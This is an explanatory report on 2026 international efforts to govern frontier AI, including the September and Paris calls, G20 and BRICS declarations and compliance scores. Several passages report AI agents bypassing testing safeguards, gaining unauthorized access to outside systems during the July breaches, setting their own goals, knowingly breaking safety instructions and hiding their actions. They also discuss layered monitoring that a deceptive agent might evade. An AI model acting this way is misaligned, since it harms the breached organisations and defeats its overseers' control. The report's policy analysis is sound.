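Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the call on 21 September, as leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had replied to Støre within ten minutes that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission.

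The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently been bypassing testing safeguards and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They name no company, but the description fits the July breaches. They add that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

The leaders want companies to adopt open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". In these tests, specialists look for dangerous abilities before customers can use a model. They might ask it to break into a copy of a hospital's network and record how far it gets. The evaluation should be independent because a company that has spent billions on a model has a strong reason to pass it. The leaders also want evaluators to have "sufficient access", since an outsider who can only type questions into the public version may see refusals and learn little about what the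 model could do without its safeguards.

This request has two problems. Only a law can make a test mandatory for every company, and no signatory promises to pass one. Testing before release also would not have prevented the incidents the leaders cite, because those happened during tests. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models hacked other organisations while the companies were testing them. To prevent a repeat, governments would also need rules on how companies contain models during testing. The "transparent safety protocols" could include such rules, but the leaders don't say so.

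They want common standards and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" from governments. Airlines report near misses so that others can fix the same fault before it kills anyone, and AI companies could do the same. If one developer reported that its agents had escaped through a particular weakness, its rivals could check their own systems that week. Left to themselves, companies have reasons to keep quiet, such as avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment.

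In their most ambitious request, the leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, make verification possible and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability that governments agree in advance is a reason to act. One threshold might be a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. If a test showed that a model could do this, the institution would call governments together to decide on a response.

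For that to work, governments would need an agreed threshold, a reliable test for it and a company or agency with a duty to report the result. The call contains none of these. It is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison explains the institution's purpose better than its method, because inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, whereas a model is a file that someone can copy in secret.

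Of the four questions, the call clearly meets the first by naming frontier models. It also covers severe harm, at least for loss of control, but doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons. It is weaker on action and a body, since the signatories mostly "call for" others to act and want UN members only to "explore" an institution. They are more specific than the governments at Bletchley about what should happen, but not much more committed to doing it.

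Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the United States could already prosecute developers under their AI and computer-crime laws. This criticism is reasonable, particularly of the European signatories, who have such laws. It is less helpful to a country like Kenya, which has little power over a company in California.

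### Which members signed

The table sorts all G20 and BRICS members by their record on three texts. The Paris call on AI safety and security is a separate text that France launched on 9 November 2026. The columns for the Paris and September calls follow the official lists from the first day. Bletchley signatures were checked only for the five countries shown. The table omits the Seoul ministerial statement (2024), the Paris summit statement (2025) and the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact (February 2026), whose signatories were not checked.

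| Members | Bletchley (2023) | September call (2026), at launch | Paris call (2026), first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Unchecked | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Germany, Turkey, European Union | Unchecked | Yes | No |
| South Africa, UAE | Unchecked | Yes | No |
| France | Unchecked | No | Yes |
| Brazil, China, India, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | No | No |
| Argentina, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, African Union | Unchecked | No | No |
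| Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran | Unchecked | No | No |

The September launch list included six of the G20's 21 members and two of the ten BRICS members, with South Africa counted in both groups. Counting the European Union among the six is generous, because Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, the EU's executive arm, and her signature did not commit the member states. France and Italy were not on the list.

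A "no" in the table means only that a government was not among the first signatories, since both calls stayed open for others to sign. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed the September call, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. That is 12 more states than in September, but Gill gave only totals, so some of the G20 and BRICS members marked "no" may have signed since.

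The most striking row contains Brazil, China, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, which all accepted strong language about catastrophic harm in 2023 but were not on the launch list three years later. For the United States, the change of government is an obvious explanation. Joe Biden was president at the time of Bletchley. According to Reporter.gr, Donald Trump told the General Assembly the day after the launch that his country would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. An American signature from 2023 is therefore poor evidence of what the United States would accept in 2026. A change of government does not explain the absence of Brazil, China or India, where Lula, Xi and Modi were in office on both dates.

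The launch list also included few countries with much to lose from AI regulation. Reporter.gr notes that the governments pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI and are not home to the leading developers. A rule on testing frontier models would place little burden on Estonia or South Africa, since the companies that would have to obey it are elsewhere. The signatures may still be sincere, but a government's willingness to regulate other countries' companies is weaker evidence of concern than willingness to regulate its own.

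### South Africa and the UAE

As chair of the G20 in 2025, South Africa had more influence than any other member over the Johannesburg declaration, which does not mention frontier models or any severe harm. Ten months later President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the September call. He was president both times, so a change of government can't explain the difference.

The July breaches are the simplest explanation for the contrast between the call and the Johannesburg text, which predates them. But they don't explain the contrast with the New Delhi Declaration, which South Africa and the UAE accepted two months after the breaches and only nine days before the call. The breaches gave both governments the same reason to worry on both dates.

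The Straits Times reports that on 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and that within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development. The BRICS leaders adopted their declaration four days after Coxon's warning, too soon for a group that works by consensus to respond.

The more important difference is probably how governments join each text. Any of the ten BRICS members could have blocked a sentence on frontier AI in New Delhi, whereas a government that disliked the September call could only decline to join it. South Africa and the UAE may have wanted the same sentence in both texts but been able to get it into only one, or they may never have proposed it to BRICS, where access and development are the usual subjects. We can't tell which from the two texts, but either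 would suggest that what the two governments sign depends more on the forum than on what they think of the danger.

The September call was also easy for a developing country to accept. Its signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and ask governments to ensure that every region has access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". In Johannesburg, South Africa had asked for much the same help for Africa, but did not mention safety tests.

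The frontier-risk warning that week came partly from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the BRICS leaders had wanted to see working when they met in Rio. The panel published a report on the day of the launch. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the report concludes that traditional safety methods are failing because agents may learn to understand their limits and get around them. The panel recommended several layers of protection, including limits on the tools agents can use, records of their activity and a way to cut the agents off. A BRICS member that wanted to raise frontier risk in the group could now quote a source that the leaders had already endorsed.

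The United States has excluded South Africa from this year's G20 meetings, so South Africa cannot propose the wording of the call in Miami. Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the European Union can still propose it.

### India, from Bletchley to the AI Impact Summit

India attended the Bletchley summit as a guest and accepted the Bletchley Declaration's wording on catastrophic harm. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit, part of the same series, whose declaration is mainly about access and benefits.

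CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's seven pillars, which the hosts called "chakras": human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, AI for science, democratising AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Only the pillar on trustworthy AI is directly about safety. In it, the participants stress the need for "robust and secure" systems and refer to a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for sharing technical resources and good practice. The platform could in principle hold tests for dangerous abilities, but CADE's summary mentions nothing specific to the most capable models or to severe harms.

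The other initiatives are also voluntary. They include a charter on spreading basic AI resources more widely, a collection of AI uses that other countries can copy, and guides to retraining workers. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster, describes a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for growth and social good. It reported 88 countries and international organisations supporting the declaration on 21 February, and CADE later counted 91. Neither names more than a few of them. Governments can more easily support a declaration that requires so little of them, so the number of supporters is weak evidence of how many worry about frontier risk.

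The New Delhi summit took place five months before the July breaches, which partly excuses the omission. But India had already accepted that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, so it did not need the breaches to alert it to the risk. The clearest difference is that India chose the pillars in New Delhi, while at Bletchley it only had to decide whether to object to Britain's first draft. The pillars are therefore probably a better guide to India's priorities than what it accepted at Bletchley.

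India then seems to have reused the summit's outline for BRICS. The main AI sentence of the BRICS leaders' September declaration lists six aims, five of which correspond to pillars from February. The other is mitigating risks, which makes the BRICS text slightly more explicit about danger than the plan it seems to build on.

Lianhe Zaobao lists India among the countries that were not part of the September call at launch. But on 15 November India signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led agreement between ten countries, including the UAE, on securing the supply chains behind AI. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) says its aims include protecting sensitive technologies and reducing excessive dependence on particular suppliers. India will evidently join a small, self-selected group on AI when the subject is access to chips and other inputs, which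 fits the priorities it set as a host. Its absence from the September call therefore does not seem to reflect a dislike of such groups, although the BRICS leaders had warned in Rio against too many separate initiatives.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have the most direct power over frontier developers, and neither was on the launch list of the September call. The United States objected partly to the proposed institution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had promoted the Carolina Principles, told the UN that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI with new global governance structures, according to Reporter.gr. China's absence is harder to explain from the call's wording, because China already asks for human control and supports talks on a new international institution in its own Global AI Governance Initiative.

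On 20 September, the day before the launch, senior American and Chinese officials nevertheless pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. They announced an AI dialogue later that week, around a meeting between Trump and Xi.

Talks between two governments have advantages for managing frontier risk. If an American model attacked a Chinese bank, officials who already knew each other could establish more quickly that it was an accident and not an act of war. They could also exchange information without the agreement of twenty other countries. But everyone else would depend on what the two governments chose to disclose, which is close to the concentration of power that the BRICS leaders complained about in Rio. An agreement to keep talking also doesn't show that either government would accept a limit on its own companies.

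### The G7 digital ministers in October

The G7 consists of seven wealthy democracies, and the European Union also takes part. All eight are G20 members. On 20 October 2026, seven weeks after the American-hosted meeting in Chapel Hill, their digital ministers met online under a French chair and discussed AI security.

春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, describes the resulting chair's statement, using the Japanese government's translation. The statement separates the risks of frontier models much as the definition of frontier risk does. One group arises from cybersecurity problems and from unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The other is misuse, such as for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers discussed what developers can do at every stage, including before a model's release, and the statement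 calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

The statement also raises the option of a dedicated high-level group. The G7 now divides the subject among four groups: its digital working group, a working group of cybersecurity agencies, a group of financial regulators' cyber experts, and a diplomatic group on cyber policy. If a frontier model caused a fast-moving emergency in several sectors at once, officials might lose time working out who should talk to whom. A single group could prevent that. However, the ministers only considered the idea, and they would rely on existing bodies and voluntary cooperation from developers for most of the technical work.

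This text does better on the four questions than anything from the G20. But France issued it as chair, so the United States may not have agreed to every sentence. Its presence shows only that it was willing to discuss loss of control in this group while leading a G20 process that left the subject out.

France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the meeting, but only for the other agenda item, protecting children online. So eight rich G20 members discussed frontier risk without the three BRICS members invited to the same meeting (Brazil, Egypt and India). It is hard to blame Brazil and India for not supporting wording that nobody asked them to discuss. Meetings like this also strengthen the BRICS leaders' argument that the UN should be at the centre.

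### The Paris call in November

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought governments, companies and researchers together to launch the Paris call. The official text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the September call among the work it builds on. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies signed on the first day. The companies included OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the July breach, and Hugging Face, the target of that breach.

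The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories also agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to collect them in a public repository. A health ministry that can't afford to test a model could then read what others had found, but it would have to trust them about any findings they withheld.

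ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes further promises that developers will set up ways to interrupt their systems and open them to qualified outside experts. Under the same promises, governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

This is the strongest of the 2026 texts on action, because the signatories "commit" themselves and some of the promises are concrete enough to check. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks enforcement power. A company that signs and does nothing would suffer some damage to its reputation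 but little else. Macron later suggested making acceptance of the call's principles a condition for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would make refusing to sign expensive, but governments would have to write the condition into law.

The leaders of Japan and the United Kingdom and the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of their countries was on the first-day list. No BRICS member was on it either. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but said that states could oversee models in different ways. By Gill's count, the number of states rose from six to 17 in about two weeks, and Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government, so the first-day list understates the support.

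The British position may matter most for the G20, because Britain holds the presidency in 2027 and the host sets the group's priorities. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the forefront of that presidency, and his government wants to advance international standards as well as useful applications. Burnham will have a better opportunity to bring frontier risk into a G20 text than any signatory of the two calls had in 2026, though he would still need the United States to agree.

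### Safety and computing power at Bridgetown

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November, treated frontier risk and unequal access as parts of one problem. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed giving every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI. The summit's call to action was for governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South.

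The two subjects overlap in testing, which requires chips and engineers, and in emergency response. Gill said before the summit that rich countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for more capacity for countries to test AI "in their local contexts" and proposed a global fund for capacity building.

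Several small countries could use shared chips to examine models whose developers have published the weights, or to test how well a model works in a local language. But they would still need a company's permission to examine its most capable private model, however many chips they had. For that, they would need the access for independent evaluators requested in the September and Paris calls.

Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Gill explained that the framework would be a structure countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty. He expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend the Bridgetown meeting. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* also reports that the organisers did not intend to adopt binding rules. Since governments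 did not negotiate or sign a text there, attending is weaker evidence of a country's position than signing either call.

Guterres also shared the BRICS leaders' worry about concentrated power. He said that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the capacity to weaponize AI was concentrated in two countries and a few firms. In Rio, the BRICS leaders had responded to this worry by asking for wider access, but had said nothing about losing control of advanced AI. The participants in Bridgetown addressed both, so a statement can call for fair access and also cover frontier risk.

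## What was done after the statements

Signing a stronger text elsewhere does not show that a government has acted on it. Researchers in Toronto and Moscow check whether governments keep the promises they make at G20 and BRICS summits by comparing those promises with what each member does before the next summit.

### How researchers score a promise

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published compliance scores for every G20 summit since the first in 2008, and the university's BRICS Research Group began scoring BRICS in 2011. Both worked for years with RANEPA, a Russian state academy in Moscow. *RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report* (Ignatov, Popova and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Toronto and Moscow teams have scored BRICS separately since the 2023 cycle because of "legal uncertainties", though they still use the same method.

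The researchers first count the commitments in a declaration. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) defines a commitment as a "discrete, specific, publicly expressed, collectively agreed statement of intent", and by that definition the G20 leaders made 174 in Rio. The researchers then score a small selection, 13 for Rio. The selection should reflect the range of the agenda and the host's priorities, and each commitment should be measurable and something a member could at least partly do within a year.

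Analysts then define what counts as keeping the promise and search government documents and news reports for what each member did. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. Anyone can send corrections, and the researchers may change a score if new information appears.

The researchers turn an average score into a percentage by adding one and multiplying by 50. Members who all score 0 therefore get 50 percent, so a score of 70 or 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Such scores are also normal. The G20 Research Group puts the G20's overall average at 71 percent, and BRICS members averaged 85 percent on ten promises from their 2018 summit, according to Daily Maverick's *SA letting the BRICS side down, report finds* (2019).

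### The AI commitments they scored

The two teams have scored AI commitments from at least three summits. The G20 Research Group's *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (2022), which the Toronto group produced with RANEPA, gives the Rome score. Raina and Batra (2024) give the New Delhi score in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, and Ignatov and colleagues give the Kazan score. The BRICS Research Group in Toronto does not seem to have published its own score for a BRICS commitment on AI.

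| Summit | What the leaders promised on AI | Final score | Members with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20, Rome 2021 | To advance the 2019 AI principles, considering the needs of small firms and start-ups | +0.45 (73%) | 10 of 20 |
| G20, New Delhi 2023 | To promote international cooperation and further discussions on AI governance | +1.00 (100%) | 20 of 20 |
| BRICS, Kazan 2024 | To encourage policy exchanges and dialogues on AI | +1.00 (100%) | 9 of 9 |

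None of the three commitments was specifically about safety, though each was indirectly related to it. In Rome, the leaders promised to advance principles that include one on robust, secure and safe AI, but their stated purpose was to encourage competition and innovation. In New Delhi they wanted to "mitigate risks", which Raina and Batra take to include safety along with privacy, digital security and bias. But a member could get full marks for cooperating and discussing governance without reducing any particular risk.

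The Kazan promise comes closest to addressing frontier risk. The BRICS leaders wanted their dialogue to help limit "malicious use", misinformation, privacy leaks and discrimination. Ignatov and colleagues define malicious use broadly enough to cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. But under their rules, a member had to deal with only one of the four risks, so a privacy law would have been enough.

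The Toronto group did not score any of the promises under the Rio declaration's AI heading, even though the leaders wrote more about AI there than in New Delhi. Wu and Kaur's most closely related result is for the leaders' promise, in the passage on disinformation, to work with digital platforms on transparency. Members scored +0.57 on it, or 79 percent.

A compliance score for Johannesburg would normally appear shortly before the Miami summit. In the meantime, *2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit Goals Set and Met* (Kaur and Wu 2025) graded the declaration's wording against goals that analysts had drafted before the leaders met. The declaration earned an A+ for closing digital divides and a C+ for AI governance. This fits the view that the leaders were more serious about access than about governance, but even the analysts' goal for AI governance did not mention severe harm. The analysts asked for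 transparency, accountability, fairness, less bias, and "safety, trust and ethical use".

### Why full marks prove little

New Delhi's perfect score is correct under the rules, but the rules were easy to satisfy. Raina and Batra count renewing an old effort as "promoting" cooperation, and their examples of qualifying actions include verbal affirmation. Their evidence for Argentina includes a seminar on AI and web accessibility for people with disabilities, and a resolution on AI for sustainable development that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. All the G20's member countries belong to the UN, so each could claim some credit for the resolution.

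These are real examples of cooperation, and accessible websites are worth having. But a government could do all of this without testing an advanced model or asking a company what its models can do.

Members also did better on AI than on most of their other commitments. The G20 Research Group scored nine commitments from the New Delhi summit, which averaged 85 percent. The lowest score for the Rio summit was 48 percent, for a commitment on humanitarian aid to Gaza and Lebanon. Getting food into a war zone is much harder than attending a conference on AI, so the gap is weak evidence of which problem governments care about more.

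The Rome result fits the same pattern. Half the members received full scores when leaders promised to put principles into practice, and all of them did when leaders promised to cooperate and talk. The comparison is only suggestive, because the scoring rules and the years were different. Scores can also rise because analysts have more time to find evidence. Argentina and Mexico had only partial scores in the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024), and both had full scores in the final report.

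A high score also doesn't show that the declaration caused anything. The Bletchley summit took place during the New Delhi scoring period and was clearly international cooperation on AI governance, but Britain was already organising it when the G20 leaders met.

The Moscow team also does not seem to have followed its own rules in the Kazan score. For full marks, a member had to promote dialogue within BRICS, tackle at least one of the named risks and use AI for development. Brazil's record covers the risks, since its Senate approved a bill in December 2024 with stricter rules for high-risk systems and plans for a new authority. The records for Russia and India both include a BRICS meeting in March 2025 about sovereign AI. Russia's also lists free technology courses for school pupils and money for AI research centres, and India's lists a planned training centre and an agreement with Indonesia.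 Neither record includes a measure against misuse, misinformation, privacy leaks or discrimination. If Russia and India were scored 0, the average would fall from 100 to 89 percent.

That is still a high score, so the error matters less than how people use the results. The Gaidar Institute's *Russian economy in 2025* (2026) reports that BRICS countries fulfilled 83 percent of the "key commitments" from Kazan, and treats this as a sign of their dedication. The figure is an average for eight of the 250 commitments. Nobody had checked the other 242, but a reader could easily take the figure to mean that BRICS had done most of what it promised.

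### Four programmes for access and cooperation

Compliance scores cover whatever actions members took. A programme is easier to track because it should eventually have a budget, staff and results. G20 and BRICS texts and speeches from 2023 to 2025, and coverage of them, mention four programmes that deal with AI.

In Johannesburg, the G20 leaders noted UNESCO's Technology Policy Assistance Facility. TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025) says the facility is meant to help countries shape AI policy by drawing on research and on what other countries have tried. This could be useful for a small ministry with no AI specialist. An adviser could also help a government write rules on advanced systems, but examining a model is different work. TechCabal gives no budget for the facility and names no country that it has helped.

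The AI for Africa Initiative, from the same declaration, concerns resources such as computing power and training. Immediately after the summit, TechCabal asked whether the initiative would attract real funding, who would run it, and how soon start-ups and researchers would have usable infrastructure. The leaders had not answered these questions in the declaration.

John Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group, told TechCabal that African governments would have to allocate budgets and build up their regulators "not five years from now, but now". He is right that the initiative can't succeed on foreign goodwill alone, but its prospects also depended on the next G20 host, the United States, which dropped most of South Africa's agenda and excluded South Africa from its meetings. The initiative need not end, because G20 members can still support African projects on their own, but the exclusion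 removed the government with the strongest reason to keep asking for contributions.

Before Xi announced the BRICS AI study group in 2023, BRICS members had promised in Beijing in 2022 to compare their approaches to the ethical use of AI and work towards a common one, according to Ignatov and colleagues. The study group was a natural place to do this. The Moscow team also had reason to cite the group, because joint BRICS bodies counted towards a good score for Kazan. Yet the records for Brazil, Russia and India between October 2024 and May 2025 include no work by the group. It may have met without publicity, but it evidently produced nothing prominent enough to be noticed by researchers looking for this kind of cooperation.

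The same records don't mention the China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center either. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun, 2025) includes a photograph of the centre's logo taken in Shanghai in May 2025, so the centre existed before the Rio summit. The article doesn't describe the centre's budget or activities, but the name suggests a focus on building and using AI.

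There is little evidence that these programmes did much in their early months, and the published descriptions of their purposes do not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. This does not make them failures, because governments designed them to spread AI and knowledge about it, and international programmes often take more than a year to produce results. A government that wants to evaluate frontier models will need to do so elsewhere, or add the task to one of these programmes along with the money and specialists it requires.

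### What the UN panel and the Global Dialogue do

The BRICS leaders in Rio wanted the United Nations to lead on AI and named two of its bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel consists of experts who assess the scientific evidence on AI. The Dialogue is a forum where governments discuss what to do about AI. The UN launched it during the General Assembly session that began in September 2025. Neither body can make binding rules, inspect a company or order it to withdraw a model.

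The division of work makes sense because most governments don't employ anyone who can judge whether a claim about a new model is true, and those that do may not trust one another's experts. A shared account of the evidence lets them argue about policy without first arguing about the facts. It also helps countries that would otherwise have to rely on what developers say about their own products.

The panel's report of 21 September 2026 directly addressed frontier risk, including the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the scientists wrote that the agents had set their own goals, knowingly broken safety instructions and hidden their actions. They did not predict that AI would eventually escape control in a serious way, but they argued that developers must reduce the risk.

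They also found a more ordinary cause, which was neglect of basic cybersecurity. Companies can start fixing that immediately, even if nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably obey. On the same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the company's management, not a group of AI agents, was responsible for the breach. An agent can behave deceptively and managers can still be at fault for giving it the opportunity.

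The panel's recommended layers of protection for agents follow the example of aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assume any single safeguard may fail and add others behind it. If an agent got around the limits on its tools, for example, the people monitoring it could notice and cut it off. An agent would have to defeat several defences instead of one, though a breach would still be possible, particularly if the agent learned to deceive its monitors.

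The panel has members from the industry it assesses. One of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, said that scientists should work out what they can and can't know about the risk of extinction, and that spreading fear does little good. Her employer stands to benefit if people worry less about AI, but it's hard to see how a panel could judge frontier systems well without anyone who has worked on them.

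### Is supporting the UN indirect action on frontier risk?

BRICS support for the UN bodies probably helps with frontier risk, even if that was not the leaders' main reason. A warning from a UN panel is harder to dismiss as a Western attempt to hold back poorer countries than the same warning from a small group of rich countries. BRICS leaders had asked for a process that gave developing countries a proper say, and it then produced a clear account of deceptive AI agents and practical advice on containing them.

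It is less clear how much credit the leaders deserve. The UN's plans for both bodies predated the Rio statement, so the leaders were supporting work already under way, and their stated concern was representation. Agência Brasil (2025) reported that the guidelines would shape the group's common position in international forums, especially in talks with the rich countries that lead AI development. A government can use a common position to ask for better safety tests, or only for chips and open models.

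The support would matter more if BRICS governments acted on the panel's advice. China is in the best position to do so, because it has leading developers and could require them to restrict and monitor their agents. Ignatov and colleagues record that in April 2025 Xi was already calling for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. Members with no frontier developers could still contribute money or experts to the panel, or apply its advice when their ministries buy AI agents.

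Leaders could jointly endorse recommendations that an expert body has already drafted, as the G20 did for crypto-assets in New Delhi. In September 2026, the BRICS leaders could not have endorsed the panel's advice on agents, because the panel published its report nine days after they adopted their declaration. They can endorse it at their next summit, and the G20 leaders can do so in Miami.

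## How officials and analysts explain the wording

Governments publish their declarations but rarely the drafts, and officials seldom explain why a sentence is missing. Evidence of their reasons comes mostly from speeches, a few people who attended the negotiations, and scholars who compare the texts. It suggests four explanations: members overlook the danger, they worry more about a different one, they leave it to other forums, or they can't agree on wording. More than one can be true, and the reasons may differ between members.

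### Neglect

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, argue that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. Their paper is about Africa, not the G20 or BRICS, but their sample includes South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and the African Union.

They divide safety risks into two kinds. "Proximate" risks come from existing systems and include disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" risks may grow as systems become more capable, and include concentrated power, weaker human oversight and AI that pursues goals harmful to people. The division doesn't quite match the one between ordinary and frontier risk, since a catastrophic cyberattack would presumably count as cybercrime, a proximate risk, though loss of control is clearly structural.

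Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They graded the documents by hand on tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, because they thought the sample was too small and varied for automated analysis. All 14 strategies got a high grade for development, but the grades for safety varied widely.

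| Grade for safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

The grades cover ethics and risk management in general, so a high grade doesn't show concern about frontier risk. Iluobe and Selvan found that when governments wrote about safety at all, they wrote overwhelmingly about proximate risks. The choice of document also affects the grades, as Ethiopia's strategy scored much higher than its leaders' speeches.

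These results agree with the sentence counts for the G20 leaders' declarations, where more sentences dealt with access than with risk and none dealt with frontier risk. The support is only indirect, because Iluobe and Selvan graded different texts and do not report checking whether other readers would have given the same grades.

Iluobe and Selvan offer a practical reason for the pattern. Disinformation has identifiable victims, including politicians targeted by deepfakes, and regulators already know roughly how to respond. Writing a bill to address weakening human oversight is much harder. A government short of money for hospitals and power stations may also treat AI safety as something it can put off until it is richer. Iluobe and Selvan accept that this is partly reasonable, but argue that infrastructure and technical standards are difficult to change once they are in place, so a government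 that waits will have fewer choices.

The largest members have shown concern about frontier AI risk, so neglect is a poor explanation for the wording. The US government examines the most powerful systems before release, and China, India and Brazil accepted the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. Agonnoude and colleagues report in *Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation* that Modi used the Johannesburg G20 summit to call for a "Global AI Compact" based on transparency, human control and safety by design. The summit's declaration, however, has only the usual reference to human oversight.

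Experts in BRICS countries have also written about the subject. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese researchers wrote with contributors from several countries, includes a section on preventing major global risks from AI. Two of the contributors work at the China branch of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, where BRICS members placed their AI study group in 2023.

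A harsher version of the charge is that governments know about the danger and fail to act. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks. In *Statement*, published after the UN debates of September 2026, he asked how many people would have to get hurt before governments did their job (Aguirre, 2026). He wants every country to require a license before companies develop and release AI systems, and to shut out those that can't meet basic safety requirements. By that standard nearly every government is negligent, including those that signed the September call for human control, so negligence can't explain why G20 and BRICS texts are weaker than others.

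If a draft surfaced showing that a member had proposed a sentence on loss of control, it would rule out neglect as the explanation in that member's case. Without such a draft, neglect remains a plausible explanation for a country like Egypt, whose strategy got a low grade for safety and whose government was not among the first signatories of either 2026 call.

### Exclusion and dependence as the greater danger

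Brazil's leaders have described a different danger. In February 2025, President Lula told the BRICS sherpas who would negotiate that year's texts that AI offered extraordinary opportunities but also posed ethical, social and economic challenges, according to NODAL's *Lula impulsa las prioridades de los BRICS*. He did not list security among them. He has also argued that any attempt at economic development now depends on AI, Brasil de Fato reports. On this view, a country without AI will stay poor, which would severely harm millions of people.

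At the Rio summit in July, Lula warned more bluntly against leaving AI to billionaires and a handful of countries. The host's English article, D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, has "millionaires", but Correio Braziliense (2025) gives the Portuguese word as "bilionários". The difference matters a little because "billionaires" points more clearly to the owners of the largest technology companies. But Lula also said that progress was impossible without companies and civil society.

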